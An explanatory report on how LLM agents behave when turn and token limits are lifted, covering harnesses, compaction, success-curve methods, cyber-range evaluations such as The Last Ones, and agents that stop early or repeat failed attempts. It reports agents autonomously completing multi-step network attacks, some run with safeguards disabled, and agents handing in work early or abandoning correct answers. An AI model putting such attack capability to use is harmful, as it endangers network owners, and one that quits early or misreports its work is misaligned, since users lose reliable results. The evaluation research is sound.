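# What LLM agents do when turn and token limits are removed

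## Turn and token limits, and what removing them means

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can act on a computer as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to fix software, and security researchers use them to attack test systems. The people who run them nearly always limit the steps, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), time or money that one attempt can use. Newer models can make use of much larger budgets, and some researchers have removed the limits or raised them so far that they rarely matter. Some agents then stop by themselves with most of the budget unused, while others keep working on a task after seeing evidence that it is blocked.

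The program around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, records the run and enforces the limits. A run begins when the harness sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, typically a command line on an isolated machine. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. The harness executes the command, appends the output to the transcript and sends the transcript back, and the model decides what to do next. A turn is one model response plus the tool call and result that follow it. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) reports that five leading coding agents needed a median of 41 to 58 turns to deal with a real bug report or feature request, and that some tasks took more than 175.

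The model has no memory between calls. Any information it needs about its earlier work has to be in the transcript, so the harness resends the whole transcript on every turn. This resending accounts for most of the cost of long runs.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Much of the evidence on long runs comes from offensive security, where success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent must retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system and submit it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a private suite of 71 such tasks, in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reused AISI's results on this suite to study large budgets.

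A correct flag shows that the agent has the answer, but not how it got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the traces of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges. They found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62 to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. In other cases the flag was exposed and the agent could just read it, and a few times the model recalled it from training.

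A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. The agent has to chain 32 steps, including reconnaissance, credential theft and movement between machines, to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, these ranges are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with initial access, so completing one is weaker evidence of what an agent could do on a defended network.

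The word "persistence" can cause confusion here because in security it usually means keeping access to a compromised machine through reboots and password changes. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, lists it as a tactic, and *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on it. This is separate from persistence in the sense of continuing to work on a task. An agent could install a lasting backdoor in ten turns, or work for a thousand turns and never get in.

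### How a run ends

A run can end in success, by the model's own decision, at a limit, or through an error.

Success ends a run only if something checks the answer during the run. With oracle feedback, the harness truthfully tells the agent whether each submission is correct and can end the run at the first correct one. Without such a check, the run ends when the model submits an answer, whether or not it is right. This is a self-stop, a term that covers every ending the model chooses, whether it claims success or gives up. A harness limit ends the run when some count reaches its cap, whatever the agent is doing. Runs can also end through errors, which include crashed test machines, lost connections and safety filters that block the model's output.

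Anyone judging results needs to know which of these occurred. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed runs on AutoLab, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks. Of 756 runs, 665 had a complete record and no infrastructure failure, and 66% of those 665 ended because the agent stopped. A higher cap would have changed little in those runs unless the agents had known about it and paced themselves differently.

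How a run is scored when it hits its limit also matters. According to *Setting Limits*, a page in the documentation for AISI's open-source harness Inspect, such a run ends early and is still scored, but nearly always as incorrect. Milner's team likewise counted any attempt that exceeded its cost cap as failed. These failures don't show whether the agent was unable to solve the task or had not finished. AutoLab instead keeps the best submission so far, so a cut-off run loses only further improvements.

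### Kinds of limit and typical values

Inspect offers most of the limits in common use. A turn limit counts model responses, while a message limit counts every entry in the conversation, including the instructions and each tool result. One of AISI's examples sets a limit of 30 messages, which allows only about 14 turns if the agent makes one tool call per turn. A time limit counts all elapsed time, while a working-time limit excludes time spent waiting, such as for an overloaded model provider. A cost limit caps spending, calculated from the tokens used and their listed prices.

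Inspect's token limit counts everything the model reads and writes by default, but a user can set it to count only what the model writes. When Gao and Peng ran Claude 4 Sonnet on 100 coding tasks without a turn limit, it read 186 million tokens and wrote 1.8 million. At that ratio, a cap of 500,000 written tokens allows about a hundred times as many total tokens as a cap of 500,000 on reading and writing combined.

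*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the AI security company Irregular, says that evaluators usually cap agents to keep tests affordable and comparable. Caps also rest on the assumption that extra budget would change little, which was true until recently because older models got stuck early. AISI deliberately sets a low cap of 2.5 million tokens on its time-horizon tests so that it can compare models over the years. These tests estimate how long a task, measured in a human expert's working time, a model can complete reliably. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon for them.

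| Setting | Limit on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Separate examples in AISI's Inspect documentation | 30 messages; 300 turns; 500,000 tokens; 15 minutes; $2.00 |
| CyberPersistBench, Chen and colleagues | 40 turns and 160 messages |
| CTF solve traces, Milner and colleagues | $3 of model use |
| SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, per McFadyen and colleagues | 50 to 250 turns |
| TerminalBench, a command-line benchmark, per McFadyen and colleagues | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, median 15 minutes |
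| Time-horizon tests, AISI | 2.5 million tokens |
| Large-budget cyber tests by Irregular, per AISI | 1,000 turns |
| Large-budget CTF tests, AISI | 50 million tokens |
| The Last Ones, per McFadyen and colleagues | up to 100 million tokens |

Readers often cannot place published scores in such a table. McFadyen and colleagues went through 61 papers, model cards, leaderboards and announcements, and found no token budget in 69% of them, no time limit in 77% and no turn limit in 93%. Even a stated limit is hard to convert into another unit. They estimated from their own recorded runs that the 50 to 250 turns of SWE-Bench Pro, a fivefold range, correspond to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens, a 34-fold range.

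### Why tokens grow faster than turns

The cause is the resending of the transcript. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to it. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, 6,000 on the third, and after *n* turns it has read

2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in all. For 40 turns that comes to about 1.6 million. For 1,000 turns it comes to about 1 billion, so 25 times the turns cost some 600 times the tokens.

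The figure of 2,000 is assumed but realistic. The averages in Gao and Peng's uncapped runs work out to roughly 1,000 new tokens per turn for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1, and roughly 3,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Cost grows more slowly than the token count, because providers store the part of a transcript they have already processed and charge less for reading it again. AISI's documentation includes a sample price list in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.00 per million fresh input tokens and $0.10 per million stored ones. At those prices, the billion tokens would cost $2,000 if all were fresh, but little more than $100 if nearly all were stored. This helps explain how AISI could allow 50 million tokens per attempt and still pay only about $10 for the average run and under $60 for the most expensive.

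The billion-token run could not take place in this simple form, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested holds 200,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a turn, the transcript would fill that window by turn 100, when the agent would have read about 10 million tokens in total. Inspect's standard agent then stops, unless the user has configured it to do something else.

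The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary so the run can continue. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. The model then reads not much more than that on any turn, so 1,000 turns use less than about 130 million tokens. The actual total would be lower because the transcript shrinks at each summary and grows back gradually. With summaries of 10,000 tokens, it would be about 70 million. On the same assumptions, AISI's 50 million tokens would last about 700 turns, which is roughly comparable to Irregular's 1,000.

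Compaction is now an ordinary product feature. AISI sets Inspect's default trigger at 90% of the context window, and OpenAI lets developers turn on a version that runs automatically on its servers. The number of tokens it saves depends on the length of the runs. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent read about twice as many tokens per run without compaction as with any of the compaction methods tested. Anything a summary leaves out is no longer available to the model, but Inspect keeps the full history, so a person auditing the run can still read it.

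### What "no limit" means in practice

An uncapped run is one whose usual limits have been removed, or raised so far that they seldom end it. Almost every run still has some limits. Even the generous set-up of McFadyen and colleagues allowed at most 999 submissions per run, 90 minutes per model response and, on tasks with tools, three minutes per tool call.

The agent that Gao and Peng call "unlimited-turn" comes closer. Its loop ended only when the model called a tool to declare the task done. Half of its runs with Claude 4 Sonnet still ended within 52 turns, and the average task cost $5.85. At the other extreme, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

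Whether a budget counts as uncapped therefore depends on the task. Ten million tokens would rarely interrupt a bug fix like those Gao and Peng studied, where the average run read around 2 million. The same budget would cut off every attempt at The Last Ones before it finished, since no model AISI tested completed that range with fewer than 30 million.

### Chosen and imposed persistence

A run may be long because the model continued when it could have stopped, or because the harness prevented it from stopping. Both can produce the same token count, so anyone drawing conclusions about the model has to tell them apart.

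Inspect's standard agent, which AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents, shows how easily the two mix. The model ends its run by calling a submission tool. If it writes a message without calling any tool, the harness sends a reply that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and tells the model to submit if it believes it has finished. AISI added this because models sometimes announce a tool call without making it. But a model that is giving up gets the same reply, which mentions submission only for a completed task. A user can also allow several attempts, in which case the harness scores each submission and sends the agent back to work if the answer is wrong. The default is one attempt, but AISI's CTF example sets three.

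Some harnesses don't let the model end the run at will. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions, the agent received only a notice that its answer had been saved and an invitation to refine it or try something quite different. The run continued until the tokens ran out or a second model judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar device, the stop hook, which responds to an attempt to stop with an instruction to keep working. The harness determines how long such a run lasts, but the agent still decides what to do with the extra turns.

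*Par for the Proof* (2026), a study of agents that shorten computer-checked mathematical proofs, gives a clear example of imposed persistence. In an early design, the agent could reason about its $3 budget, and it stopped after spending $1.00 to $1.40 and compiling only two to eight attempts. The researchers then withheld the budget from the agent and had the harness open a new session from the best proof so far whenever the agent submitted with money left. Someone who saw only the total spending might call this agent persistent, although it may have tried to finish several times.

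The transcript usually shows whether the model continued on its own or the harness made it continue. If the model submitted or said it was giving up, and the harness then sent a message that started a new stretch of work, the continuation was imposed. A model that issues another command unprompted after one fails is continuing on its own. Totals of turns, tokens or dollars don't show the difference, and few publications report more than totals.

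## Running an agent on a very large budget and measuring what the extra effort buys

To measure the effect of a larger budget, researchers let agents run far past the usual cap and record how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded. This shows which successes a smaller cap would have missed. McFadyen and colleagues did this on five benchmarks with six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reanalyzed AISI's earlier runs of a partly different set of models on its 71 CTF tasks and on The Last Ones.

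### How the runs worked

The agent got 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 30 million on the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It got 10 million on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' checklists). The cyber runs had gone up to 50 million tokens per CTF task and 100 million on The Last Ones. The agent had no tools for research or testing on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, but on the other benchmarks it could run commands and see the results.

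All the models ran in the same simple harness, with compaction and up to 999 submissions per run. After each submission that did not end the run, the harness sent the agent the same message, inviting it to refine its answer or change its approach.

The repetition guard, which stops a run after three or more equivalent answers, ended most of the unsuccessful runs long before the 999th submission. It normally compared only answers that the agent submitted with no other tool use in between, but on FrontierMath it compared them even if the agent had done calculations between submissions.

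McFadyen's team ran every task five times with oracle feedback and five times without it. On HealthBench, the feedback was the points scored. Without feedback, a run could continue long after the agent had solved the task. The cyber runs all had oracle feedback.

The harness imposed much of the persistence in these runs, so the results measure what extra effort can achieve, not how long agents would have continued on their own.

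### Success curves

The main tool for presenting such results is the cumulative success curve, which gives the average score as a function of the tokens used. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the best score that any of its submissions achieved. On most benchmarks this is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first achieved that score. The run's own curve is

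*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for a set of *N* runs is the average

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢ(*t*).

Suppose four runs have a cap of 10 million tokens. One solves its task after 1 million tokens, one after 3 million, one after 8 million, and one never does. The success rate is then 25% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% with 3 million and 75% with 8 million. One set of long runs provides an estimate of the success rate for every smaller budget.

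The estimate is accurate only if the agents would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap. An agent that knows its limit may pace itself, as the proof-shortening agents in *Par for the Proof* did when they could reason about their $3 budget.

To see whether a curve was still rising when the tokens ran out, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the growth rate at the cap:

*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

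The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) converts it to percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that gained 3 points in the last doubling was gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase.

They called growth weak if it was below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or less than 0.3 points in the last doubling. This threshold is easy to exceed. With five runs on each of 71 CTF tasks, there are 355 runs, so two that succeed in the second half of the budget are enough. Any claim that a model was "still improving at the cap" should therefore include the size of the improvement.

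### What large budgets bought on cyber tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published the first clear evidence that larger budgets improve results on cyber tasks. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private task collection, with a large budget per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 onward kept improving at large budgets, while older models gained less. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that cyber evaluations typically allow.

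The samples were large enough to establish the effect, but AISI says they were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. AISI also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness. The harness can't be the whole explanation, though, because models of different ages gained different amounts in the same type of harness.

In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To show how much the budget can matter, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.64 doublings, or an average of about 5.4 points per doubling.

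If the same line continued, the model would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens and 50% at about 660 million. The line hits zero at about 1 million tokens. A straight line can describe only the middle of the real curve, because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. Within that range, each further gain of 5.4 points requires doubling the total number of tokens, which quickly becomes expensive.

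AISI later offered an explanation for the steady rise. Its researchers took 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR, and compared the time a skilled person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

At those exponents, a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. If a test collection contains tasks of widely varying lengths, each doubling of the budget lets the agent complete more of them, and average success rises by the same amount each time.

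AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour's work uses millions, and a week's work uses billions. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted law. Even with an exponent of 1.0, an hour's work would use 60 times as many tokens as a minute's, while the rule implies about 1,000 times as many. The rule is accurate to an order of magnitude at best for planning a budget, and the variation around the trend is large.

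### Why newer models gain more

A newer model could do better on a large budget because it solves harder tasks, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it, so a single lucky run was not enough. For tasks within reach, they compared how often models succeeded and how many tokens they wrote before solving the task.

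On the CTF tasks, newer models improved in three ways. The regression compares the oldest model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, with the newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. Over that year, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points, and success rates on reachable tasks rose by about 22 points. The number of tokens written per solution fell to about a quarter of the oldest model's. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, it fell to about 40%, so the drop is not only due to comparing different tasks.

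Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on all except HealthBench, but they clearly saved tokens on only four. They saved no significant amount on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. A newer model may therefore cost more to run than its predecessor because it keeps making progress on tasks the older one could not solve.

AISI also found that newer models, despite their better averages, did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test collection. Someone running an agent on one particular job can't assume that a newer model and a larger budget will help.

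### Gains by domain

The table compares performance at each benchmark's usual budget with performance at the cap McFadyen's team used. Where published budgets span a range, it uses the upper end. The last column divides the performance gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase, so the rows are comparable.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested cap, tokens | Increase | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
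|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam both rose about 12 points, while those on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench hardly changed. TerminalBench scores also rose little, but only because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the cap. In proportion to the extra tokens, they rose nearly as steeply as FrontierMath scores. All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the CTF tasks were still improving when their tokens ran out. HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget helping very little, since 625 times the tokens added a third of a point.

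The SWE-Bench Pro result applies only to budgets that are already large. AISI puts the improvement from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens at about 25% across TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The 0.3-point result is therefore not evidence that capping coding agents at half a million tokens is harmless.

The repetition guard also helped flatten the curve. With oracle feedback, 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 0.3% because it had used up its tokens. Nearly all the unsuccessful runs ended before reaching 30 million tokens. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39% of the unsuccessful runs with feedback used their whole budget. The flat curve for SWE-Bench Pro shows that models ran out of new answers under this prompt. They might still solve more tasks on the same token budget with a harness that restarted them from scratch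 or gave them better tools.

The mathematics result is the least secure of the large gains. It rests on 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models, with a spread of 11.0 points against an average of 12. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A larger budget can add almost nothing to a score that high, so the 12-point average gain describes models up to March 2026 on problems that were hard for them.

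### Why feedback matters

Extra tokens help an agent most when it can find out whether its last attempt worked. When an exploit fails, the target returns an error or nothing at all, and either result rules out some possibilities, so the agent can use its next thousand tokens on a narrower problem. On HealthBench, the agent can't find out whether its advice to a patient was good. It can reread and rephrase its answer for millions of tokens without learning anything new. AISI likewise found the strongest gains in code, cyber tasks and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes.

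Comparing runs with and without oracle feedback tests part of this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no way to check an answer, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 without. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where agents could run code, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success. SWE-Bench Pro fits the explanation less well, because agents could run code there too, but feedback still raised the gain from 12.7 to 16.0 points, a small but significant difference. HealthBench doesn't fit either, since telling an agent its score did not significantly help it improve its answer.

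On TerminalBench, feedback mainly changed how quickly agents improved. Agents with feedback achieved 90% of their total improvement by the fifth submission, while agents without it needed up to 14 submissions.

Even without feedback, a second or third try improved results. Averaged over both conditions, the gain from the first submission to the best result was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points. It was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all of the gain came within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it took 12 or 13 submissions, mostly short attempts at an answer.

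The curves for HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro are flat despite these gains, probably because a few extra answers use few tokens, so most of the benefit arrives within the usual budget. The HealthBench figures also use different scales. The resubmission analysis counts any answer above a set score as a success, while the success curve uses the score itself. On such tasks, letting an agent submit three times probably helps more than giving it ten times the tokens.

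Oracle feedback is realistic only for some uses. A programmer with a good set of tests has something close to it, and so does an attacker, who can usually tell whether a stolen password works. A doctor who asks an agent to assess a difficult case, or a researcher with an open question, does not have it, so the results without feedback are a better guide for them.

### Correct answers that get lost

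The success curve counts a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct, so it can never fall, even when the agent replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In that case, a user who receives only the final answer would get the wrong one, but the run would still count as a success.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this mattered by rescoring the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct answer kept it, so scoring the last submission did not lower the success rate. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

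Oracle feedback removes this problem during a test because the run ends at the first correct answer. Ordinary use needs a substitute, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a person who looks at every candidate. Without one, a longer run gives the agent more chances both to find the right answer and to abandon it, and the cumulative curve still counts the answers it abandoned as successes.

The number of attempts also raises the risk of rewarding a lucky guess. McFadyen's team removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with 999 submissions could simply try every option. They also tested the language model that graded the remaining answers against two stronger ones. It accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, a rate of about 0.05%. If a grader accepts wrong answers with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success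 in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

or about 0.5% for ten attempts. That is far too little to explain the gains on Humanity's Last Exam.

Grading on HealthBench was much noisier. On a set of answers that the two stronger graders scored alike, the original grader's score was more than 0.2 too high for 17% and more than 0.2 too low for 18%, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Such errors cancel in an average, but not when the analysis keeps the best of several scores, because an answer the grader overrates can become the recorded result while an underrated one drops out. Some of HealthBench's apparent gain from repeated attempts is therefore probably grading noise, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are symmetrical.

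### One long run or several short ones

The same number of tokens can go to one long run or to several shorter ones that start afresh. In a long run, the agent can build on what it has learned about the task, while starting afresh frees it from an early mistake.

The usual measure for this comparison is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs solves the task. To compare at equal cost, McFadyen's team divided a total budget *B* by *k* and counted only solutions found within *B*/*k* tokens. If *c* out of *n* recorded runs met that condition, the estimate is

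pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With ten recorded runs, two of them successful within a fifth of the budget, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Splitting the full budget into ten runs, instead of using it for one long run, raised average success on all five benchmarks. Success rose from 50 to 78% on HealthBench, from 42 to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, by 6 points on TerminalBench, and by 3 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro they needed 23 to 30 million tokens to do so, because each run needs enough tokens to read the code and make progress.

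McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models benefited less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did better with one long run than with ten short ones. A plausible reason is that newer models recover from their own mistakes more often, so they gain less from starting over.

Like the success curve, pass@*k* reflects what a user gets only if somebody can recognize the correct run. A user who has ten different medical assessments and no way to choose among them does not get the 28-point gain.

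The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but short runs can fail on a long attack like the one in The Last Ones. No model that AISI tested finished that range on fewer than 30 million tokens, so splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would have produced no complete attack.

### The Last Ones and a harder range

Claude Mythos Preview made the first complete attack on The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance. But the newer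 version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

All these models would have scored zero on a test that stopped at 10 million tokens and counted only complete attacks. Counting steps is more informative because it separates a model that is still advancing from one that is stuck. AISI saw Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ran the newer version five times and found that its average leveled off at a high number of steps, but short of all 32. The two findings are compatible because a run that has completed all 32 steps can't raise the average any further.

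Some weaker models leveled off much lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the budget, which McFadyen's team attributes to a lack of ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar result for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long attack organized.

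Money was not much of an obstacle in these tests. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is downloadable, like GLM-5.2, but it performed worse than Sonnet 4.5.

AISI has since built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the public versions might refuse the same work.

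Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Even allowing for the head start, the fastest attack on the harder range cost less than one full-length run of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. The budget an attack requires can fall quickly as models improve, so a threshold such as 30 million tokens applies only to the models AISI had tested at the time.

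Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real products without planted flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's easy, medium and hard tasks, and its successful runs cost substantially less at the same assumed price per token. Most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved, and neither model solved any task in the top category.

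### Time horizons depend on the budget

AISI estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as tasks take human experts longer, then finding the task length at which that chance is 80%. A two-hour horizon means the model would succeed on four out of five tasks that take an expert two hours, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

The time horizon rises with the token budget, because long tasks are the first to hit a cap. For the most capable models in its study, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range. AISI counted a run as successful at a given budget only if it had solved the task within that many tokens. The model and the tasks were the same at both budgets, so the increases come from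 the budget alone.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI notes that the longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the estimate extends the fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. The newest models also solve the longest tasks nearly every time, which leaves few failures to show where their success rate would start to drop. This is why AISI had earlier said it could not calculate horizons for them without the cap of 2.5 million tokens. The later estimate uses a statistical penalty in the fit, which may keep the result finite but doesn't make up for the lack of longer tasks.

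The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. Using the cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before its follow-up study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

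## How long agents work before they stop on their own

Many agents don't use the extra turns and tokens they get when limits are raised, so raising the limits doesn't always show what they can do. In the largest study of this behavior, agents ended most runs themselves, typically with about two-thirds of the budget left. On security tasks, agents more often work until they reach the cap, but much of that work repeats or slightly varies something that has already failed. Both results suggest that agents don't try every option even when the limits allow it.

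Where the harness lets agents end their own runs, unlike in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, researchers have seen four patterns, and one run can contain several of them:

- Early hand-in: the agent submits its work or claims success although more work would probably have improved the result.
- Repetition: the agent tries a failed command again, or changes only a detail such as a username or file path.
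- Change of approach: the agent drops a failed idea and tries one that rests on a different assumption.
- Work after success: the agent already has a correct result but keeps going.

### Early hand-in

Zheng and colleagues analyzed AutoLab runs in which seven models each attempted 36 tasks three times. The tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a better model, had time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget. That is less than 40 minutes on a two-hour task, the most common length.

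Zheng's team also analyzed 1,517 published runs by nine models on FrontierSWE, a set of 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. About 77% of the runs ended early, at a median of 53% of the allowed time. The published records don't include the reason, but in 98.5% of the runs that ended early, the agent made a graded submission in the last 5% of the run, so most of these agents probably stopped on their own.

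Models differed widely on AutoLab. The gains in the table are points on a 100-point scale and exclude those made in the first 5% of the budget. The last two columns show these gains divided by the full budget and by the time the agent worked.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget allotted | Gain per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
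| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the least by the deadline but the most per hour of work, partly because they stopped before progress slowed. Early stopping doesn't fully explain their hourly advantage, because between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third. A benchmark score at a fixed deadline therefore reflects both how well a model works and how long it works before stopping.

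The success curves used to judge large budgets also combine agents that have stopped with agents that are still working. Progress on AutoLab was much slower late in the budget than early on. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the slowdown to agents that had already stopped and the rest to slower progress in the runs that continued.

#### What triggers a stop

Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. Agents were most likely to stop just after submitting work. Once the researchers controlled for time since the last submission, time since the last improvement no longer predicted stopping, and neither did the current score. An agent scoring far below the model's other runs was about as likely to stop as one scoring far above them.

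On AutoLab, agents stopped soon after 6% of the submissions that set a new best score and 14 to 16% of the others. It is unclear whether submitting causes agents to stop. In many cases, the agent had probably decided to finish before it submitted. About a fifth of AutoLab submissions had descriptions that suggested the agent was wrapping up, and agents stopped soon after 31% of these, compared with 5% of the rest.

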